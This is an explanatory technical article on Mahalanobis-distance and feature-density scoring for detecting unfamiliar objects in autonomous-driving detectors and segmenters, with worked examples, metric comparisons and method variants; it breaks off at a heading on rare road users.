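# Mahalanobis Distance and Feature-Density Scoring in Driving Object Detectors and Segmenters

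## What does it mean to score a driving frame by feature density?

Feature-density scoring estimates how unfamiliar an input is to a trained neural network. As the network processes an image, it computes feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe what the image contains. Engineers fit a probability model to the feature vectors of the training data, then compute the model's probability density at the vector of each new input. A low density suggests that the training data contained little that resembles the input. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. It measures how far a point lies from the mean of a class, in units of the class's spread in each direction.

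In deep learning, researchers first used these scores on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Automated cars rely on other kinds of networks. A driving frame is one camera image or one sweep of a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. A frame can contain dozens of objects, and a camera image has a million pixels or more. The car's software must detect whether the frame contains anything unfamiliar and locate it.

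### What a detector and a segmenter compute

A driving frame might show a residential street with two cars parked at the kerb, a cyclist approaching, a pedestrian waiting at a traffic light, and a sofa in the lane ahead that has fallen off a van.

An object detector finds every instance of a fixed set of classes and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. For this street, the list would include two cars, a pedestrian, a bicycle and its rider, and a traffic light. Ordinary driving detectors have no "sofa" class, so they either draw no box around a sofa or draw one and label it as one of their known classes. 3D detectors, which often use lidar, return rotated boxes with a position, a size and a heading.

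A semantic segmenter assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, pavement, building, sky or car. It does not separate instances, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) points out, so if the two parked cars overlap in the image, they form a single region of "car" pixels. The sofa's pixels also receive a class, because the segmenter cannot leave a pixel blank.

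Both networks have a backbone and a head. The backbone is a large stack of layers that turns pixels into features. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its deeper layers respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects. The head is a smaller set of layers that turns those features into boxes or pixel labels. The features are arranged in a feature map, a coarse grid over the image with one vector in each cell. In the last stage of ResNet-50, a widely used backbone, each vector has 2,048 numbers.

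A segmenter's feature map gives one vector per pixel once it is upsampled to the image's size, but scoring a detector's output requires one vector per object. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, sample the feature map at a 7 × 7 grid of points inside each box and average the 49 vectors into one vector of 2,048 numbers. Other researchers take the vector from inside the detection head, after further layers have processed it.

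### Why a confident label is no evidence of familiarity

Classification heads usually end in a softmax, which converts a raw score $z_k$ for each class into a probability $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose the raw scores for one box are 5 for car, 1 for person and 0 for bicycle. The softmax gives "car" 97.6%. Now subtract 6 from all three, so that the box matches every class badly: −1, −5 and −6. The result is again 97.6%. Only the differences between the scores survive, and a high confidence therefore means "car rather than person or bicycle". It carries no information on whether the object looks like any car in the training data. (Some detectors score each class separately instead, but their training, too, only rewards telling the known classes from one another and from the background.)

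Such errors are easy to find. Lee and colleagues show a detector that labels a giraffe "horse" with 0.96 confidence. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) pasted a tiger into a street scene, and a strong segmenter labelled it "person" with high confidence.

A density model scores the feature vector itself. The common Mahalanobis form models each class as a Gaussian and uses the distance to the closest class as the score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the standard methods. The distances to the classes need not add up to one, so a vector can be far from all of them at once. For the giraffe, Lee and colleagues ranked the box's Mahalanobis distance against those of known objects in boxes of similar size. About 2 in 1,000 of those objects were as atypical, compared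 with 92 in 100 for a real horse.

The same paper also shows a zebra that resembles a horse and passes the test. A density model can only use the information the features retain, so if the network gives a zebra and a horse nearly the same vector, no distribution fitted to those vectors will separate them.

### New objects and new conditions

A frame can be unfamiliar in two ways. Semantic shift introduces a new kind of object, such as the sofa. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes their appearance, as when the same street is seen at night, in fog, or through another camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y|x)$, stays fixed. Its examples include a blurred camera,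 heavier rain than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads being driven in Britain.

The two shifts call for different responses. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), when a new class appears, the network has no correct label for it and should make no prediction. At night the labels remain valid, but accuracy may drop. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the shifts as two independent axes, and a frame can move along both, as when the sofa lies in fog.

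A density score is a single number and can rise because an object is unfamiliar or because the scenery is. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for finding unknown objects on roads, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) compared methods built on feature statistics from one set of German-style street scenes with other approaches. They found that a change of scenery typically degrades the feature-based methods, most visibly on a test set with many kinds of road surface. An unfamiliar cobblestone raised the score much as an unfamiliar object would. Blum and colleagues had already reported that varying visual appearance misleads both feature-based scores and other kinds.

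Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. For Chan and colleagues, an anomaly is an object that fits no training class, so an alarm on a car in a novel colour is an error. Hodge and colleagues want a monitor to detect when the car leaves its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its developers made their safety case, so an alarm in unexpected fog is correct. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a traffic sign belongs to the domain but appears in too few training images for the network to learn it. A density model may well flag the sign, though the driver would not understand why.

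Class boundaries are blurry, as Chan and colleagues illustrate with cars, vans and rickshaws. They therefore added a second task, finding any obstacle on the road whether or not its class is known.

### From one picture to a whole frame

A driving frame requires many feature vectors and decisions, while an image classifier needs only one of each. A distant car covers a few pixels, a near one may run off the edge of the image, and the network computes rather different features for the two. Lee and colleagues set a single threshold for one Mahalanobis-type score on BDD100K, a large set of dashcam-style recordings. They grouped the known objects by box size and contact with the image border, then measured the share of each group that fell in the most anomalous 5% of the reference distribution. It ranged from 0% to 36.6% across groups, so with one threshold for the whole frame, most false alarms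 would fall on certain kinds of box.

Driving data also has many cars but hardly any examples of some other road users, which makes it difficult to estimate a typical feature vector for the rare classes.

During training, a detector learns to label every region without a labelled object as "background", including walls, hedges, litter bins and unlabelled sofas. An unknown object can therefore end up with no box and so no object score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticizes the usual evaluation of detectors because the standard metrics rank only the predicted boxes and cannot reveal that the detector missed the main unknown object in the image. Segmenters have a related problem with pixels that annotators leave unassigned. Chan and colleagues note that these are not strictly anomalies, since they appeared in the training images.

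A score can apply to an object, a pixel or a whole frame. An object score belongs to one box and indicates whether its label, such as "car", is doubtful. A pixel score needs no box, so it can mark a sofa that a detector missed, but it doesn't show where one object ends and the next begins. A frame score is one number for the whole image or sweep, which an engineer can use to decide whether the car should slow down or whether to keep the recording for later training. Frame scores usually combine many local scores, and a plain average works badly for small hazards because they cover so little of the image. In the road-obstacle data of Chan and colleagues, an obstacle covers 0.10% of the image on average.

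### The datasets

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of public collections. Four of them mainly supply known scenes, and three supply unknown objects.

- Cityscapes contains street scenes from European cities with a class for almost every pixel. Most road-anomaly studies train their segmenter on its 19 evaluation classes.
- BDD100K consists of driving sequences filmed with iPhones, with labels for several tasks, and is a common source of known objects for camera detectors.
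- KITTI is an older driving benchmark that researchers still use widely for 3D detection.
- nuScenes provides camera and lidar recordings for 3D detection and has its own composite accuracy score.
- Lost and Found has real hazards lying on German streets, filmed with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. The original labels also count children and bicycles as hazards, although Cityscapes contains both, and later benchmarks remove those images.
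- Fishyscapes, by Blum and colleagues, has three parts. One pastes animals, furniture and other objects from the photo collection Pascal VOC into Cityscapes images, one pastes in objects from the web, and one relabels Lost and Found.
- SegmentMeIfYouCan, by Chan and colleagues, uses only real images: RoadAnomaly21 (100 images with unknown objects anywhere in the scene) and RoadObstacle21 (327 images with obstacles on the road).

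### AUROC, AP and FPR95

Three metrics recur in the results, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a detector boxes 20 known and 4 unknown objects, and sorting them from most to least anomalous gives this order: one unknown, one known, two unknown, ten known, one unknown, nine known.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown object scores as more anomalous than a random known one. The unknown object scores higher in 67 of the 80 unknown-known pairs here, so the AUROC is 83.8%, compared with 50% for random scoring.

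Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. Going down the list, one computes the share of objects so far that are unknown each time an unknown object appears. These shares are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/15, and their average is 67.1%.

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, and its meaning depends on which group counts as positive. If known objects are the positives, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20. It then also accepts the unknown object in fifteenth place, which is one of four unknown objects, so FPR95 is 25%. If unknown objects are the positives, the threshold must catch all four to reach 95%. That means flagging everything down to fifteenth place, including 11 of the 20 known objects, so FPR95 is 55%.

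| Metric | 20 known, 4 unknown | 2,000 known, 4 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| AP (unknown as positive) | 67.1% | 26.3% |
| FPR95, known as positive | 25% | 25% |
| FPR95, unknown as positive | 55% | 55% |

The right-hand column replaces each known object in the list with a hundred and keeps everything else the same. Of the metrics, only AP changes. AP is low when a method's few true finds are mixed in with many false ones. Blum and colleagues chose it as their main ranking metric because unknown pixels are so scarce, and they included FPR95 for safety.

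AP figures from different datasets are not directly comparable, because a random score gets an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels. That share is about 14% of evaluated pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and about 0.3% in RoadObstacle21. In tests by Chan and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AP of 20.0% on RoadAnomaly21, about 1.4 times the random baseline, and 20.9% on RoadObstacle21, nearly 70 times the baseline.

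FPR95 is even easier to misread because, unlike AUROC, it depends on which class counts as positive, and both conventions go by the same name. Studies of detectors usually count known objects as positive, as do Lee and colleagues and the detector benchmark in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025). This convention goes back at least to early work on classifiers such as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Road-anomaly leaderboards count anomalous pixels as positive. Lee and colleagues report an FPR95 of 57.0% for the Mahalanobis distance, with BDD100K as the known data and photographs from the general-purpose collection MS-COCO as the unknown, which means that 57% of unknown objects pass as known. The 87.0% that Chan and colleagues report for it on RoadAnomaly21 means that catching 95% of the anomalous pixels requires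 flagging 87% of the ordinary ones. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found both conventions in the literature, and some papers that do not state which they use.

Lee and colleagues compared softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance in a detector, using AUROC. With BDD100K as known and MS-COCO as unknown, softmax reached 75.9% and Mahalanobis 88.1%. With Pascal VOC as known, softmax reached 83.2% and Mahalanobis only 58.0%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Lee and colleagues then raised the Pascal VOC figure to 91.5% with a Mahalanobis-type score that uses features from an earlier layer and compares each box only with boxes of its own size and border contact. The BDD100K result also calls for caution because the known objects come from dashcam-style frames and the unknown ones from ordinary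 photographs, so some of the separation might reflect the style of the image instead of the object.

A good AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold, which has to be fixed before the car meets anything unknown. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a softmax-based score on a classifier of small images, using one threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the known images. At that threshold, the score missed 4.3% of the images from one unknown dataset, 11.4% from another and 50.9% from a third, a set of house numbers on which the AUROC was still 89.9%.

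## How is the density of a feature vector estimated?

The most common density model for deep features fits one Gaussian to each class, with the same covariance matrix for all classes. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted this model to the features of classifiers trained in the ordinary way, without retraining them. (This is a different group from the Lee, Park and Kang of the detector experiments.) Later researchers replaced the Gaussians with more flexible densities, or kept them and corrected the score. All the accuracy figures below come from classification, nearly always of whole images, and none come from detectors or segmenters.

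### From a softmax to Gaussians

Let $z$ be the feature vector that enters a classifier's last layer. That layer computes the raw score for class $c$ as $w_c^\top z + b_c$, with learned weights $w_c$ and a learned bias $b_c$, and the softmax turns the scores into class probabilities $P(c|z)$. Now build a classifier in the opposite direction. Pick a class with probability $\beta_c$, then draw $z$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the same $\Sigma$ for every class. Bayes' rule gives

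$$P(c|z) = \frac{\beta_c\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \Sigma)}{\sum_j \beta_j\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_j, \Sigma)}.$$

The exponent of each Gaussian expands to $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The first term doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels from the fraction. The fraction is then exactly a softmax with $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c$.

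Gaussians with a shared covariance therefore imply a softmax, but other distributions can produce the same softmax. Kimin Lee and colleagues claim only that trained features might be Gaussian. To test this, they replaced the softmax of a 34-layer ResNet with a rule that picks the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. Accuracy stayed about the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, which contains images of house-number digits.

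Fitting the model takes one pass over the $N$ training examples, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1N \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top.$$

For a new vector, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ and the confidence score are

$$d_c^2(z) = (z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c), \qquad M(z) = -\min_c d_c^2(z).$$

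A low $M$ means that the vector is far from even the closest class. Because the classes share $\hat\Sigma$, ranking vectors by $M$ is the same as ranking them by their density under the best-fitting class.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose features have two coordinates, and the fitted covariance has variance 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation. The mean feature vector is (0, 0) for cars and (8, 0) for pedestrians.

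The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance to the car mean of $3^2/4 = 2.25$. For (0, 1.5) it is $1.5^2/0.25 = 9$. The second point is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is more unusual because car features vary little in that direction. If car features are Gaussian, about 32% of cars have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, and about 1% have a larger one than the second.

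The corresponding softmax, with both classes equally common, ranks the two points in the opposite order. It gives (3, 0) an 88% probability of being a car and (0, 1.5) a 99.97% probability. Moving the second point to (0, 15) raises its squared Mahalanobis distance from 9 to 900 but leaves its softmax probability unchanged. The two class means have the same second coordinate, so the softmax doesn't depend on it.

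### Input perturbation and several layers

Kimin Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first alters the image before scoring it. The method finds the closest class $\hat c$, computes the gradient of $M$ with respect to every pixel, and shifts each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence:

$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big).$$

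The network then processes the perturbed image $\hat x$, and the score is computed from the new features. Unlike an adversarial attack, which changes pixels to make the network fail, this perturbation moves the image towards its closest class. Known images should respond more strongly than unknown ones, which is meant to widen the gap between their scores. The method requires a backward pass and a second forward pass. In a driving frame each box has its own closest class, so applying the method unchanged to a detector would require a separate gradient for each box.

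The other refinement uses several layers, because early layers can hold information that is lost by the last one. For each chosen layer $\ell$, the method averages the feature map over its spatial positions into one vector, fits separate means and a separate covariance, and computes a score $M_\ell$. The final score is a weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$, with weights from a logistic regression trained to separate known from unknown validation images.

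Each step's contribution was measured with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the unknown. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced the comparison method, ODIN, a softmax score with its own input perturbation.

| Score | AUROC | Unknown images rejected when 95% of known images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 86.6% |
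| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| with input perturbation | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| with several layers | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| with both | 99.1% | 96.4% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence but lost to ODIN. The method's lead came from its refinements, whose settings were chosen using 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from the same dataset that served as the unknown. A carmaker couldn't choose settings this way because it has no such sample of the unknown objects its cars will meet.

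Kimin Lee and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the tuning with adversarial images instead of unknown ones. The results often held up, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of SVHN images that the full method rejected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN's share fell to 12.2%, still well below the full method's.

### Gaussian mixtures

The score $M$ looks only at the closest class. A Gaussian mixture adds up the density from all of them:

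$$p(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c), \qquad \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big)}{\sqrt{\det(2\pi\Sigma_c)}}.$$

The weight $\pi_c$ is usually the share of training vectors that belong to class $c$. The sum $p(z)$ is the marginal likelihood of $z$ over the classes and the denominator of Bayes' rule. A softmax divides by it, so the softmax output does not show how large $p(z)$ was. In the two-dimensional example, with equal weights, $p(z)$ is about 0.029 at (3, 0) and 0.0009 at (0, 1.5), a ratio of about 33.

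When each class has its own covariance, the determinant in the denominator of the density matters. Suppose pedestrians vary more than cars, and their covariance has determinant 16, with square root 4, against 1 for cars. A vector at the same Mahalanobis distance from both means is then four times as dense under the car class, since the pedestrian class spreads its probability over a larger region. A score that keeps only the distance therefore no longer measures density.

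The computation needs $\Sigma_c^{-1}$, which doesn't exist if a class has too few examples. This is a serious problem for rare road users. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance can fix it. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) use $\Sigma + C\cdot I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, on features scaled to unit variance. At $C = 0$ this gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and as $C$ grows it becomes more like Euclidean distance. They found that $C = 1$ worked across their datasets and networks.

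Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that flexible mixtures have worked in small-scale settings where researchers also changed the network's training to counter feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar vectors. They report that attempts to add a mixture to networks already trained for ImageNet, a collection of over a million training images in 1,000 classes, have so far failed.

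### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow gives up the bell shape altogether. It is an invertible network $g$ that maps each feature vector $z$ to a vector $u = g(z)$ of the same length, and training adjusts $g$ until the $u$ vectors of the training data look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula converts the simple density of $u$ into the density of $z$:

$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(g(z); 0, I\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

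The determinant measures how much $g$ stretches space around $z$. If $g$ expands a tiny region to twice its volume, the density in $z$ is twice the density in $u$.

A single Gaussian is the simplest case. The map $u = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$ turns it into a standard Gaussian, and the squared length of $u$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The map's determinant is the same for every $z$, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In the example above, (3, 0) becomes (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) becomes (0, 3), with squared lengths of 2.25 and 9.

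To bend space and not just rescale it, $g$ needs layers that are nonlinear but still easy to invert. The affine coupling layer is a common choice. It splits the vector into two parts, $z_a$ and $z_b$, and leaves the first unchanged:

$$u_a = z_a, \qquad u_b = z_b \odot \exp\big(s(z_a)\big) + t(z_a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks. Inverting the layer takes no inversion of $s$ or $t$, because $z_a$ is available unchanged: $z_b = (u_b - t(u_a)) \odot \exp(-s(u_a))$. The logarithm of the determinant is simply the sum of the entries of $s(z_a)$. The next layer swaps the roles of the two parts, and a flow stacks several such layers and adds up their log-determinants.

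For example, if $z = (1, 2)$ and the networks output $s(1) = \ln 2$ and $t(1) = -3$, then $u = (1,\ 2\cdot 2 - 3) = (1, 1)$. The standard Gaussian density at $u$ is 0.0585, and the layer stretches space by a factor of 2, so the density of $z$ is $0.0585 \cdot 2 = 0.117$. Training maximizes the average log density of the training vectors.

The extra flexibility of flows improved detection only slightly in the one direct comparison considered here. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fitted one-layer flows to the features of a network trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. The flows reached an AUROC of 76.1%, against 74.9% for Gaussians on the same task. They were small and of a related type (masked autoregressive), so the comparison doesn't show how well a deeper flow would do.

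### Which directions carry the signal

To see why the distance works at all, it helps to split it up. If $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance and $\lambda_i$ the variances along them, then

$$d^2(z) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = v_i^\top(z-\mu).$$

Each direction contributes its own term, just as the two coordinates did in the example with cars and pedestrians.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the assumption that all classes share a covariance. A softmax compares vectors mainly by angle, so each class tends to stretch out from the centre in its own direction. To find out why the score works anyway, they tested the 512-dimensional features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The nine directions with the most variance gave 94.1% classification accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave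 only 20.5%.

For detecting SVHN images, the pattern reversed. The 503 low-variance directions gave an AUROC of 94.1%, the nine high-variance ones gave 88.1%, and all of them together gave 93.9%. So the directions that are nearly useless for classifying the object detected unfamiliar images about as well as the full feature vector did. Kamoi and Kobayashi then ignored the class labels and fitted one Gaussian to all the training data, which also scored 93.9%.

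Ren and colleagues found the opposite with CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as unknown. The unknown images stood out only in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the known and unknown images were equally far from the mean, and these directions added a lot of noise to the total.

The two results use different kinds of unknown images. House numbers look unlike anything in CIFAR-10, so researchers call them far out-of-distribution, or far-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same style of picture but different objects, which makes the task near-OOD. A sofa on the road, filmed by the same camera as the cars, is arguably closer to near-OOD, although neither paper tested road scenes.

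A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how noise across many coordinates can hide a clear difference in one. Known vectors had 1,024 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two known classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first coordinate, and the unknown classes had means of −3 and +3. The other 1,023 coordinates had the same distribution for every class. The unknown means were therefore eight standard deviations from the nearest known mean, a gap that would be obvious in a plot of the first coordinate. This gap adds $8^2 = 64$ to the squared distance, but the sum over all 1,024 coordinates has a standard deviation of about 45 across known vectors, and the AUROC was 83.1%.

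### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Their remedy subtracts the noise. They fit a second Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training vectors without regard to class, and score

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \min_c \big(d_c^2(z) - d_0^2(z)\big),$$

where $d_0^2$ is the squared distance under that background Gaussian. Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio: it measures how much better a specific class explains the vector than the training data in general does. In a coordinate that is the same for every class, the two Gaussians agree and the terms cancel. The simulation's AUROC rose to 100%.

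The gain was smaller on real features. For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as unknown, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, while plain softmax confidence reached 80.1%. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 88.5% to 89.7%. Among the networks trained from scratch, the largest gain was on bacterial DNA sequences, from 53.1%, barely better than chance, to 69.0%. On these sequences, the plain distance scored 66.2% early in training and then declined as the classifier grew more accurate, while the relative distance improved along with the classifier.

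Fine-tuning a large pretrained network removed most of the relative distance's advantage. A vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 scored 94.4% with the plain distance and 93.1% with the relative one. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning deletes many of the features that don't distinguish classes, which would leave little for the subtraction to remove.

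The cancellation also has a drawback, which the two-dimensional example shows. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, the background Gaussian has its mean at (4, 0), a variance of 20 along the first coordinate and still 0.25 along the second. The relative distance of (3, 0) is $2.25 - 0.05 = 2.2$, and that of (0, 1.5) is $9 - 9.8 = -0.8$. The order has flipped, so (3, 0) now ranks as the more distant point. Even (0, 15), which is far from both classes, scores −0.8. Real features never separate this cleanly, but the signal lost here is the low-variance one that Kamoi and Kobayashi found so useful for detecting house numbers.

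Other corrections for near-OOD cases change the covariance instead of the score. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tested an adaptive covariance on the near-OOD part of OpenOOD, a common benchmark for image classifiers. With a ResNet-18, the average AUROC rose from 68.8% for the plain distance to 79.8%.

### Dimension and sample size

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, objected to the estimation itself. The final feature vector of a ResNet-101 has 2,048 dimensions, but a typical class has about 1,000 training images. In a simulation with 1,000 points per class, they gradually increased the number of dimensions, and at 1,000 dimensions the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, which is chance.

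They proposed the local outlier factor instead, which fits no distribution. It estimates the density of the training data around a new vector from its 20 nearest neighbours, then compares that with the density around those neighbours. The factor is close to 1 for a typical point and larger for one in a sparse region. In the simulation it stayed above 80%.

The simulation favoured the outlier factor because the true covariance was the identity matrix. The Euclidean distance it used was therefore already the right metric, while the Mahalanobis method had to estimate half a million covariance entries to arrive at the same distance. The gap was smaller on real images. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown, Mahalanobis reached 90.5% and the two versions of the outlier factor reached 92.4% and 93.2%. The methods tied at above 99% on several other pairings. The outlier factor avoids the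 input perturbation and its tuning, but it has to search the stored training vectors for neighbours at every prediction.

The shared covariance partly answers this objection because it pools the deviations from every class. On ImageNet, that gives more than a million vectors for estimating one matrix. The objection is strongest when each class has its own covariance or the whole training set is small.

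COMBOOD, by Rajasekaran and colleagues, combines both approaches by adding a nearest-neighbour score on the network's final features to a Gaussian log density. The Gaussian is fitted instead to the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. These form short vectors, so the covariance takes little compute to estimate. The sum outperformed the older Mahalanobis method in all of their OpenOOD experiments, and nearest neighbours alone in most.

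### Vectors of very different length

Even with plenty of data, the plain Mahalanobis distance performs inconsistently across models. Müller and Hein compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs checked to contain no ImageNet class. When the threshold accepted 95% of the known images, 31.3% of the unknown images were also accepted as known for one vision transformer, and 58.2% for SwinV2-B, a transformer with higher classification accuracy.

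They traced the difference to the feature vectors' length (norm). In high dimensions, vectors from a single Gaussian all have nearly the same length, close to $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. The lengths in SwinV2-B varied far more, both within a class and between classes, so neither the Gaussian shape nor the shared covariance fitted the features.

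The length of a feature vector then affected its score. As a vector shrinks towards zero, its distance to class $c$ tends to $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, whatever its direction. Short vectors therefore received low distances whether the image was known or not, and many unknown images have short vectors. This also explains some obvious misses, such as plain black or single-colour images that scored as familiar. With three different networks, the plain distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 such artificial tests.

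The fix divides every feature vector by its length, $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert_2$, before estimating the means and covariance and again before scoring. All three networks then passed all 17 tests. Across 44 ImageNet models and five unknown datasets, the average share of unknown images accepted as known fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. With the relative distance, it fell from 41.8% to 38.9%. On CIFAR-100, the average over eight models fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

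Three of the 44 models got slightly worse after normalization. Two were transformers trained with a recipe that already produced well-behaved lengths, and the plain distance had been excellent in both. In the better one, the share of unknown images that passed rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third was a ResNet-50, where that share rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

### Distances to the other classes

All of the distance scores so far depend on one class, the nearest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to the rest as well. They sorted the distances from each image to every class mean and found that known images tend to be close to one class and about equally far from the others. For unknown images the curve is flatter. The score adds a term for the spread:

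$$S(z) = -\min_c d_c^2(\hat z) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c^2(\hat z)\big],$$

where $\hat z$ is the normalized vector and a higher score means more familiar.

Suppose there are four classes, and two vectors are each at a squared distance of 40 from their nearest class. The first vector's squared distances to the four classes are 40, 100, 100 and 100, with a variance of 675. The second's are 40, 50, 60 and 70, with a variance of 125. Both vectors get the same Mahalanobis score, but with $\alpha = 0.05$, the new score is −6.25 for the first and −33.75 for the second.

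The theory behind it is neural collapse, a pattern that classifiers approach late in training. Each class's vectors move towards their mean, and the means become equally distant from one another. If $C$ class means are all a distance $K$ apart, a vector exactly at its own class mean has a squared distance of 0 to that mean and $K^2$ to each of the other $C-1$. The variance of these squared distances is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. Kim and Yoon prove that an unknown object's vector has a lower variance if its direction is far enough from that of every class mean. Unknown objects that resemble a known class may not meet that condition.

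On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the AUROC was 80.2% for the plain distance, 87.8% after normalization and 88.6% with the variance term. Most of the gain came from dividing by the length. The variance alone reached 59.9%. On CIFAR-100 the added term raised the AUROC from 82.8% to 83.8%, and on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 91.1%, below the 91.8% of a nearest-neighbour score. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ on validation sets that included unknown images, so the variance term reintroduces part of the earlier tuning problem, though only one number has to be set.

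The gain also depended on the number of classes relative to the length of the feature vector. The means of $C$ classes can be equally spaced only if the vector has at least $C-1$ dimensions. The ViT-B transformer has 768 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its AUROC improved by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for each of the other two networks. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, far more than the 18 needed for the 19 evaluation classes of Cityscapes.

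## How can a covariance be estimated for rare road users?

When each class has its own covariance, genuine trailers, ambulances and other rare road users look unfamiliar because driving data contains few of them.

*nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the dataset of that name, reports about 10,000 times as many annotations for the most common class as for the rarest. The ratio in KITTI is 36 to 1. *Panoptic nuScenes* (2021), which adds a label to every lidar point, lists police vehicles and ambulances among the rare classes.

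Researchers often drop rare classes or merge them with others. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), a study of objects cropped from BDD100K, merged bicycles with motorcycles because it had too few images of them, and removed trains to keep the classes balanced. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) removed animals from nuImages, the camera-image companion to nuScenes. Its training set still had 202,947 cars and only 3,285 trailers.

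### Why known objects of a rare class look new

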